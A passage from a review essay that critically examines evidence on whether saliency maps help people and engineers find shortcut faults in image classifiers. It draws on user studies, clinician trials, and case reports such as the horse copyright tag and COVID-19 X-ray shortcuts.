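Participants still valued the explanations. They said they would switch to a system without explanations only if it were, on average, 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk uses such as autonomous driving. The question was hypothetical and the figures average over all four kinds of explanation, but people were apparently willing to give up a lot of accuracy for explanations that had helped them little.

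*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) questions some of HIVE's other ratings. It argues that people disagree too much when they have to rate vague concepts on a fine-grained scale. This criticism mainly concerns explanations that compare an image with stored examples, not heat maps.

### When maps taught people the network's rule

The most encouraging result comes from *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021), a study with 1,150 online participants. Each participant studied five images with the network's outputs, then predicted its output for seven new images, and repeated this twice with new examples. Some saw maps while studying, but nobody saw them during the tests, so a map could help only by teaching people something that applied to new images.

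The experiment had three tasks. One used a new version of the wolf-and-husky classifier, which relied on the background. Another used a network that sorted leaves into two plant families that are hard to distinguish by shape. The last used a network that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The control map marked eye-catching parts of the image. These are the average accuracies over the three tests:

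| Map shown while studying | Wolf or husky | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Control map | 59% | 77% | 56% |
| Plain gradient | 66% | 85% | 60% |
| Integrated Gradients | 71% | 83% | 59% |
| SmoothGrad | 74% | 85% | 56% |
| Grad-CAM | 82% | 83% | 54% |
| Occlusion | 75% | 83% | 55% |
| Gradient × input | 66% | 80% | 57% |

Grad-CAM raised participants' accuracy on wolves and huskies by about 20 points, and occlusion and SmoothGrad also helped significantly. Nobody had told the participants about the background, so the maps helped them discover a shortcut. The control map didn't help, which suggests that the benefit came from information about the network. This is better evidence that maps help people detect shortcuts than the ratings in Adebayo and colleagues' planted-fault studies, which measured how willing people were to recommend a network rather than what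 they had learned.

However, the task was easier than most audits. The classifier relied heavily on one obvious cue and had mislabelled half of the example images, so participants could see what happened when the cue didn't match the animal. A developer checking a network before release may not have images like these.

On leaves, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients helped significantly, but Grad-CAM did not. On foxes, no method helped. A method that works well for one task may therefore be a poor choice for another.

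Colin and colleagues suggest that maps don't help people with the fox task because they show which parts of the image the network used, but not which features of those parts. Learning that the network uses the ears doesn't help much if both species have similar ears and the relevant difference is in their shape. Consistent with this, they found that the maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. But they compared only three tasks, so some other difference between them could explain the pattern.

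### Do faithfulness scores predict usefulness?

If deletion scores predicted how much a map helps people, developers could skip most of these expensive trials. Colin and colleagues tested this by comparing each method's deletion score with its usefulness, which they defined from people's accuracy at predicting the network:

$$\text{usefulness} = \frac{\text{accuracy after studying with maps}}{\text{accuracy after studying without maps}}$$

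They averaged this ratio over the three tests. Grad-CAM scored 1.34 on wolves and huskies, so people who had studied its maps were about a third more accurate. Deletion scores did not predict usefulness. If anything, the relation was slightly negative, since some of the least useful methods had among the best deletion scores. Deletion scores also did not indicate that maps would fail on foxes.

This doesn't mean that unfaithful maps are better, because the comparison covers six methods on only two tasks where maps helped at all, and a deletion test's result can depend on the colour that replaces the deleted pixels. A faithful map can also be too speckled for a person to read. Simpler maps tended to be more useful on wolves and huskies, but the pattern was unclear for leaves.

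Scores for how well a map locates the object are no better at predicting whether it helps people. Nguyen and colleagues compared three such scores with how often people recognized correct labels as correct. The highest correlation was 0.22, and most were close to zero. Kim and colleagues also found almost no relation between how well Grad-CAM located the object and how confident people were in the prediction. Developers often use these scores to choose between methods, although the scores measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

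### Trials with doctors

Doctors know more about their images than online workers know about dog breeds, so maps might help doctors more. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical imaging systems (*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 2026). Most used attribution methods, and about two thirds had ten or fewer clinicians.

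Trust rose in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly, and decisions improved in 23 of 34. Only six studies directly tested safety, for example by including wrong advice on purpose. Two of these found a benefit and two found harm.

The 23 positive results for decisions exaggerate the benefit of maps, because some of the improvement came from the AI's advice. In one of these studies, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans alone, then with the AI's prediction, and finally with a SmoothGrad map as well. Their accuracy was 82.5%, 87.7% and 88.5%. Ud Din and colleagues list the rise from 82.5% to 88.5% as a positive effect, but only the last 0.8 points came after the map was added. That gain was about seven correct readings out of 875 and was not statistically significant. The surgeons always saw the map last, so the gain could have come from looking at the scan again. When the explanations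 prompted surgeons to change a decision, 31% of the changes were wrong.

Other studies in the review also offer little evidence that maps help. Adding colour-coded maps to an AI's predictions did not make 16 orthopaedists more accurate. In a breast cancer study with 28 clinicians, accuracy fell as the AI's output became more detailed, including maps of the tumour's location. In an emergency department, 45 physicians used an AI with Grad-CAM maps to read chest X-rays for COVID-19, but neither the AI's advice nor the maps visibly changed their diagnoses.

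A few results are more favourable. In one study, 16 clinicians were more accurate with maps from lower layers of the network than with maps from higher ones, so the design of a map may matter. Two other studies, one with nine clinicians and one with four, found that accuracy rose after the clinicians received explanations, but these samples are very small.

Ud Din and colleagues also cite a larger experiment from outside their main sample, in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions. Heat maps, with or without numerical details, did not reduce over-reliance on the AI's wrong suggestions. The researchers had designed the explanations by hand, so noise from an attribution method can't explain the result.

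### A brain-scan trial with visual annotations

A trial in *The Lancet Digital Health* looks more promising at first. According to Yesil's *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (2026), 50 radiologists and 75 less experienced clinicians each looked for bleeding in 50 head CT scans. They worked without AI, with AI predictions, or with AI predictions and annotated scans. The AI was right in 80% of cases.

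When the annotated advice was correct, the odds of a right diagnosis were 1.84 times as high as without AI. A clinician who is right 80% of the time without AI would then be right about 88% of the time.

This doesn't show that the annotations helped, because the comparison is with readings done without AI. The trial also included readings with unannotated predictions, but for that comparison Yesil reports only that participants found the annotated version slightly more useful. It is also unclear whether the annotations were saliency maps, since they could have been outlines from a network trained to find bleeding.

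Yesil also reports that clinicians lost more accuracy by rejecting correct advice than by accepting wrong advice. This is partly to be expected, because the AI was right in four cases out of five, which gave clinicians four times as many chances to reject correct advice as to accept wrong advice. Still, it means a map could improve decisions by raising trust, as long as the AI is usually right and people can still recognise its errors.

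### Surgeons preferred to see the AI's uncertainty

In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* (Khan, Adams and colleagues, 2026), 47 neurosurgeons rated five ways of explaining an AI that outlines anatomy during pituitary surgery. The saliency map had the lowest average satisfaction score (3.62), and a map of the AI's certainty for each area had the highest (4.18). The saliency map scored statistically significantly lower than both the certainty map and a numerical certainty score, but not the other two explanations.

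The surgeons also ranked the five explanations alongside a plain outline with no explanation. They did not rank the saliency map significantly above the outline. One surgeon complained that the map showed where the AI was looking "but not whether it's confident about its predictions". Others said it emphasised the obvious structures, whereas the most dangerous areas in surgery are between them.

The ratings reflect first impressions of an idea, because every surgeon saw the same still image, with overlays that Khan and colleagues had drawn by hand using invented values. The study did not measure accuracy or reliance, so surgeons could prefer a certainty map even if it did not make surgery safer. A certainty map will also be wrong whenever the AI assigns high confidence to a wrong answer.

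### Why a map can raise trust in wrong advice

Nguyen and colleagues noticed that heat maps often highlighted the main object even when the label was wrong. If a classifier mistakes one dog breed for another, the map may still highlight the dog's head. A user who sees a sensible region highlighted then becomes more confident in the wrong label.

How much more confident they should be depends on how often good and bad predictions come with normal-looking maps. By Bayes' rule,

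$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{normal map})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{normal map})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(\text{normal map}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{normal map}\mid\text{wrong})}$$

In an invented example, the AI is right 80% of the time, and its maps look normal for 90% of right answers and 85% of wrong ones. A normal map should raise the user's confidence only from 80% to 81%. But a user who assumes that only 30% of wrong answers come with normal maps will be 92% confident, and will expect fewer than half as many errors as there really are.

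If right and wrong answers have similar maps, looking at the maps more carefully won't help users tell them apart. Users would need to know how often the maps look normal when the AI is wrong. A team can estimate this by showing people maps of known errors.

People may also look at maps too little to catch errors, even when the maps are faithful. Ud Din and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which physicians paid no more attention to saliency explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

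Some researchers have tried explanations that make clinicians compare alternatives before accepting an answer. In one study in the review, 16 clinicians saw similar past cases, and their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9% without signs of complacency. In another, ten clinicians saw evidence for and against a diagnosis, which improved their accuracy and brought their trust closer to the AI's actual reliability. Both studies are small, but they address a weakness of ordinary heat maps, which usually show evidence for only one answer.

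## Case reports and engineering studies of real faults

Participants in these trials could look at saliency maps but could not test what they saw in them. Engineers can compute maps for thousands of images, and when they notice an odd pattern, they can edit the images or retrain the network to see whether the pattern matters. Reports of this work contain the strongest evidence that saliency maps can expose real faults.

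### A classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 kinds of object. One was a neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises small patterns in an image with statistics. Their average precision for horses was almost equal, at 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the older classifier, so the test results gave no sign of a problem.

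The team then made maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Each neuron $j$ divides its relevance $R_j$, the share of the output score that reaches it, among its inputs in proportion to their contributions $z_{ij}$:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j$$

If a neuron has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2.

The neural network's maps marked the horse and its rider, while the older classifier's maps marked the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag. The tagged photographs came from a single horse-themed website. Researchers had used the benchmark for years without noticing the tags.

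The maps suggested that the older classifier relied on the tag, and editing the images confirmed it. When the team removed the tag from a photograph of a horse, the older classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the neural network's output barely changed. When they added the tag to a photograph of a sports car on a meadow, the older classifier labelled it "horse". The maps showed the team what to edit, but this evidence comes from the classifier's own outputs, so it would hold even if LRP were unreliable.

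Lapuschkin and colleagues call such faults Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. They suggest that the older classifier's design contributed to the fault. It computes separate features for different areas of the image, so it can easily rely on anything that always appears in the same place.

### Clustering the maps of a whole dataset

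Nobody can inspect thousands of maps carefully, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis), which sorts them into groups. It shrinks each map to a grid of 20 by 20 cells and links it to the maps most similar to it. Let $W$ be the table of links, with a 1 for each linked pair and a 0 otherwise, and let $D$ contain the number of links of each map on its diagonal. The program then computes the eigenvalues of

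$$L = D - W$$

The number of eigenvalues equal to zero is the number of completely separate groups. Four maps that form two linked pairs, for example, have the eigenvalues 0, 0, 2 and 2. Real groups are rarely completely separate, so the program looks for a few eigenvalues near zero followed by a sudden jump. A person then examines the groups. (The team used a version of $L$ that also adjusts for the number of links.)

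SpRAy found that the older classifier recognised horses in four ways: by the horse and rider, by the hurdles at riding events, by the tag in upright photographs, and by the tag in wide ones. The same analysis, run on the photographs themselves, grouped them by colour and composition and did not separate out the tag. Comparing the two classifiers' accuracy class by class did not point to horses either, only to birds, dogs and sheep.

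However, the team had already found the tag by looking at individual maps. A better test of SpRAy is a fault it revealed in the neural network, one the team had missed when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand. The network accepts only square images, so the software padded other photographs by repeating their border pixels. In aeroplane photographs this padding was mostly plain blue sky, and one group of maps showed that the network used it to recognise aeroplanes. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed the fault.

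The aeroplane case is good evidence that saliency maps can reveal a fault nobody suspected. It also shows that the way people use the maps matters a lot, because people who looked at the same kind of map one by one had missed the fault.

### COVID-19 classifiers that failed at other hospitals

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) investigated why classifiers that seemed to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays might fail in practice. They followed several recent papers in taking the positive and negative images from different sources. Their first dataset had 408 positive X-rays from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative X-rays from a single American hospital. Any systematic difference between these sources would predict the label perfectly.

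The classifiers did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. DeGrave and colleagues tested two other explanations for the drop. Simpler models generalised no better, and the gap remained when they counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease. Classifiers trained on the Spanish images also did badly on the first dataset, although the Spanish images all came from one region.

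Testing at other hospitals revealed the problem, and the maps helped the team find its cause. The team used Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines, here X-rays of patients without COVID-19. The maps sometimes marked the lungs, but they also marked the image edges, the shoulders, arrows drawn on the image, and the letters marking the patient's left or right side.

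DeGrave and colleagues say that such methods provably mark important pixels and no others. That is too strong, as the earlier example of a hospital tag with a score of zero showed. But they also tested what the maps suggested. They swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray and recorded the change in the log odds of COVID-19, the natural logarithm of the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. If $r$ of the $n$ random patches have a larger effect than the marker, the p-value is

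$$p = \frac{r+1}{n+1}$$

The positive X-ray's log odds fell by 5.63, more than for any random patch. The negative X-ray's log odds rose by 13.85, which means the marker from the positive image multiplied the classifier's estimated odds of COVID-19 by about a million. The reported p-value of 0.005 for this increase means that four random patches had a larger effect.

In the positive images, the shoulders also tended to be at the upper border. Moving the shoulders of a negative X-ray into the top corners multiplied the classifier's predicted odds of COVID-19 by about 700, and again only four of 1,000 random patches had a larger effect. The random patches are a useful control, but most of them would be less bright and sharp than a marker. Swapping in a marker from another negative X-ray would have shown whether the marker's style mattered or just its brightness. The evidence is still much stronger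 for the shoulders and markers than for the other regions, which the team did not edit in this way.

DeGrave and colleagues found some of the same cues without saliency maps, by training generative networks to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The networks changed the lungs in the images, but they also added or removed side markers and altered the borders. The classifiers reliably gave the altered images the opposite label. Unlike a saliency map, this method shows what differs between two sets of images, whether or not a particular classifier uses it. Training each network took about a week, compared with five hours for a classifier.

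DeGrave and colleagues argue that explanations should be a prerequisite for clinical use because tests at other hospitals can miss shortcuts. For example, COVID-19 rates may differ between men and women, and networks can recognise a patient's sex at a new hospital too. This is a good reason to look for shortcuts in more than one way, but saliency maps may also miss them, because a reviewer could not tell from a highlighted chest that the network was using the patient's sex.

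Saliency maps are also poorly suited to cues that cover the whole image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that differences in sharpness and contrast revealed the label in COVIDx, a public collection of chest X-rays. It used a separate network to detect each kind of difference and did not use saliency maps. The marketplace team likewise found their file-format shortcut by re-encoding the files. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcuts as a major reason early COVID-19 research produced no clinically viable imaging models, and offers tools for checking the data before training.

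### Faults in models trained without labels

Many classifiers now build on a model that someone else trained without labels for the task. The model turns each image into a list of numbers, called a representation, and gives similar lists to images it treats as similar. A fault in the representation can spread to every classifier that uses it.

In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) examined PubMedCLIP, a medical model, with BiLRP, a version of LRP that shows which pairs of regions make two images similar. They found that the model treated two COVID-19 X-rays as similar because both had text on them. A classifier built on this model had an accuracy of 88.6%, averaged over the two classes. It correctly classified all 45 negative test images from an American hospital, but misclassified 10 of the 25 negative images from the collection that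 also supplied the positive ones.

A table of errors by source would have revealed this weakness. Kauffmann and colleagues point out that BiLRP did not require source labels, which developers don't always record. The errors are consistent with text having misled the classifier, but they don't prove that it did. The team has stronger evidence for some other models, because they changed the suspected cue and in some cases repaired the model. The truck and fish results below are accuracies, and the product defect results are F1 scores, which have a maximum of 1.

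| Model and task | Original test | What changed in the test | Changed test | Changed test after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, trucks | 85.0% | Logo added to every image | 80.5% | 85.0% |
| Network trained with labels, trucks | 83.8% | Logo added to every image | 83.2% | |
| Barlow Twins, fish | 83.1% | Only images with people | 75.6% | |
| Network trained with labels, fish | 86.2% | Only images with people | 84.2% | |
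| D2Neighbors, product defects | 0.92 | Smoother resizing | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore, product defects | 0.92 | Smoother resizing | 0.85 | 0.96 |

For CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, a BiLRP map attributed the similarity between two pictures of garbage trucks to a logo. Adding a logo to every picture lowered accuracy by 4.5 points, and removing the internal features that responded most to text restored accuracy. Both results support what the map suggested, but earlier work had already found that classifiers use logos to recognise garbage trucks, so the team had a reason to look for this.

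The fish result is less clear. The maps of Barlow Twins marked people instead of fish, and its accuracy fell by 7.5 points on images that contained people. But these images were selected rather than edited, and the network trained with labels also lost 2 points on them, so they may have been harder for other reasons.

In product inspection, a heat map can look right even when the model has a fault. D2Neighbors gives a photograph a high anomaly score if it differs from all the photographs of good products. Its heat maps mostly marked the real defects, with some weaker marks on the background. Kauffmann and colleagues then divided the scores by spatial frequency, which separates coarse shapes from fine detail. Much of the background's contribution to the score came from very fine detail unrelated to the defects.

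This led to a testable prediction that if the detector relied on fine detail, it would get worse when that detail disappeared. When the team switched to a better resizing program, which smooths the image slightly, the share of missed defects rose from 4% to 26%. Blurring every image before passing it to the detector solved the problem and raised the original F1 score slightly, to 0.94.

Here an explanation led to a test and then to a repair that worked, although an ordinary heat map would not have been enough. Engineers could also have found the fault with little effort and no explanation, by trying a second resizing program. The study doesn't show which approach would find more faults in the same time.

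*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) reported such faults in anomaly detectors trained without labels, although Kauffmann and colleagues present their later study as the first to show them in models trained this way. Every detector in the 2020 study relied on the wrong evidence in at least some cases, judging by how well its maps matched the marked defects. Combining several detectors reduced the problem.

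### Grouping failures to choose new training images

Engineers can also have a program analyze the maps, without looking at them themselves. *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2020) presents HUDD, a tool designed to help carmakers' suppliers find out why a network fails. HUDD takes the images that the network got wrong, uses LRP to compute the relevance of each neuron in an internal layer, and groups the images with the most similar relevance scores. The idea is that the network probably failed on the images in a group for the same reason.

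The team tested HUDD on six networks, four of which monitor a driver's gaze, eyelids, head position and facial features. For the gaze network, HUDD sorted 5,371 failures into 16 groups. An engineer who looked at five images from each group would see only 80 of the failures.

Fahmy and colleagues checked whether the groups made sense by comparing them with the settings of the simulator that had produced the images. They counted a group as explained if its images shared a known difficulty, such as a gaze close to the border between two directions. This was true of 13 of 15 groups for gaze, 8 of 14 for eyelids and 15 of 17 for head position. In the other two head-position groups, the faces showed white teeth, which the training images did not. Engineers might overlook such a cause, but these comparisons cannot confirm that the teeth caused the errors. To test this, engineers would have to render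 the same faces with closed mouths and see whether the errors disappear.

HUDD also picks the new images closest to the groups of failures as training data. The fairest comparison is with the same number of random images, since both methods then need equal labelling. The results are accuracies over ten repetitions.

| Network's task | Before retraining | Random images | Images chosen by HUDD | HUDD's lead |
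|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 95.95% | 95.80% | 96.23% | 0.43 |
| Open or closed eyes | 88.03% | 92.33% | 94.41% | 2.08 |
| Head position | 44.07% | 66.30% | 68.13% | 1.83 |
| Facial features | 44.99% | 73.83% | 75.23% | 1.40 |
| Traffic signs | 81.65% | 92.73% | 93.03% | 0.30 |
| Eyeglasses | 84.12% | 96.67% | 97.04% | 0.37 |

Fahmy and colleagues report improvements of up to 30.24 points, but training on randomly selected images accounted for 28.84 of those points. HUDD added between 0.30 and 2.08 points over random selection. This gain may be smaller on new images because HUDD, unlike random selection, chose training images that resembled failures in the same test set the team later used to measure accuracy.

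The maps may not be necessary either. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (2022) describes SAFE, a later method from the same researchers. SAFE groups failures by appearance, using features from a network already trained on general photographs, and needs no access to the inside of the network that failed. Their *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023) compares 99 ways of grouping failures, some with heat maps and some without. The best one used general image features and no heat maps. Its groups almost always contained a single kind of failure, and every cause had its own group. This work shows that grouping failures is useful, but gives little reason to use heat maps to do it.

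### Warning a driver before the system fails

Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022) built *ThirdEye*, a run-time monitor for self-driving systems that treats unusual attention maps as a sign of unusual conditions. It turns each map into a single number, for example by averaging its pixels. Another version trains a second network to reproduce normal maps and uses its error on the current map as the number. The monitor raises an alarm if the number exceeds a threshold.

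In a driving simulator, the ThirdEye monitor predicted 98% of the failures caused by bad weather, poor lighting and deliberate changes to the driving network, and did better than an earlier monitor. Its warnings came up to three seconds before a failure, which could be enough time to slow down or stop.

The 98% means little without the false-alarm rate. A monitor that makes one decision per second and raises a false alarm in 1% of the seconds when nothing is wrong would give about 36 false alarms per hour, and drivers would soon switch it off. Failures that experimenters cause in a simulator may also be easier to detect than those on a real road.

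Researchers have to compare saliency maps with the camera images they come from to find out whether the maps are worth the extra computing. *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) did this for PilotNet, a network that steers a car, by training a second network to predict PilotNet's steering errors, once from camera images and once from saliency maps. Errors above five degrees counted as unsafe. The version trained on saliency maps predicted errors better and caught more of the unsafe ones. The study was preliminary, but it is direct evidence that saliency maps can make useful information easier for a monitoring network to learn.

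Engineers can also estimate a network's uncertainty instead of using a saliency map, for instance by training several networks and checking whether they disagree. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) compares uncertainty estimates with ThirdEye and with SelfOracle, a monitor that checks how well a second network can reproduce the camera image.

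A monitor can use saliency maps to catch errors even if the maps aren't faithful, as with the imaginary text classifier whose heat map marked punctuation when it was wrong. The monitor's success therefore wouldn't show that engineers can use the same maps to find out what went wrong.

### Training a network to ignore marked regions

If a map shows that a network relies on the wrong region, developers can try to train the reliance away. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, did this by adding a penalty for large gradients in regions that an expert had marked as irrelevant. In its simplest form, the quantity that training reduces becomes

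$$\text{error on the labels} + \lambda \sum_i A_i \left(\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\right)^2$$

where $S$ is the network's score, $A_i$ is 1 for a marked pixel and 0 for any other, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Ross and colleagues report that on several datasets their networks generalised much better when conditions changed between training and testing. That is the right kind of evidence, because it measures the network's behaviour and not the appearance of its maps.

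Developers can't tell from the maps alone whether the penalty worked. In the earlier X-ray example, where either the lesion or the hospital tag was enough for the full score, the gradient for the tag is zero when both are present, so the penalty for that image is zero too. Training can therefore produce clean maps without removing the shortcut. Developers need to test the retrained network on images with the tag added or removed.

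Porres, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Guiding Attention in End-to-End Driving Models*, apply a related idea to networks that drive a car directly from camera images. They add a term to the training objective that guides the network's attention, to improve both the driving and the maps. These aims need separate tests, because a network that has learned to produce intuitive maps may drive no better. An engineer who later looks for faults will also find those maps harder to interpret, because the network was trained to make them look right.

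Penalties also require someone to know the irrelevant region in advance, and in that case there are simpler remedies, such as painting over the tag in every training image or adding it equally often to images of both classes. A penalty has to do better than these to justify the extra effort. Ross and colleagues also offer a version that needs no markings. It trains several classifiers that fit the data in different ways, so an expert could choose the one whose decisions have the most sensible basis. This might help when nobody has identified the shortcut yet.

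### Why case reports cannot give a detection rate

Published cases can't show how often saliency maps reveal faults, because researchers rarely publish searches in which the maps revealed nothing. Ten published cases would mean a detection rate of 83% if they came from 12 searches of faulty networks, but only 1% if they came from 1,000.

False alarms go unreported for the same reason. An engineer who sees a highlighted corner, edits it and finds no effect will usually move on without reporting it. Experiments with planted faults provide both rates, but only for artificial faults.

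The choice of method may add to this bias. Some of the researchers behind the horse and anomaly-detector studies had helped develop LRP, so they knew how to use it well and had an interest in showing that it works. Other teams may find fewer faults, though this doesn't cast doubt on the faults these researchers confirmed by editing images.

These cases also don't show how much the maps sped up the discovery. The horse tag was visible in the photographs, and anyone who had checked the corners of each class's images for text would have found it. Nobody did so for years, which is an argument for maps. But that doesn't show whether an engineer with a day to spend would find more faults by using maps or by sorting errors, checking the data and editing images.

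A team could measure this by deciding in advance which networks to audit and recording every audit, including those that find nothing. Half of the auditors would use maps and the other half would spend the same time on other checks. Counting the faults that both groups miss is the difficult part. Some would appear only when the networks are used in new hospitals, with new cameras or on new roads, so the team would have to keep monitoring them after the audit.
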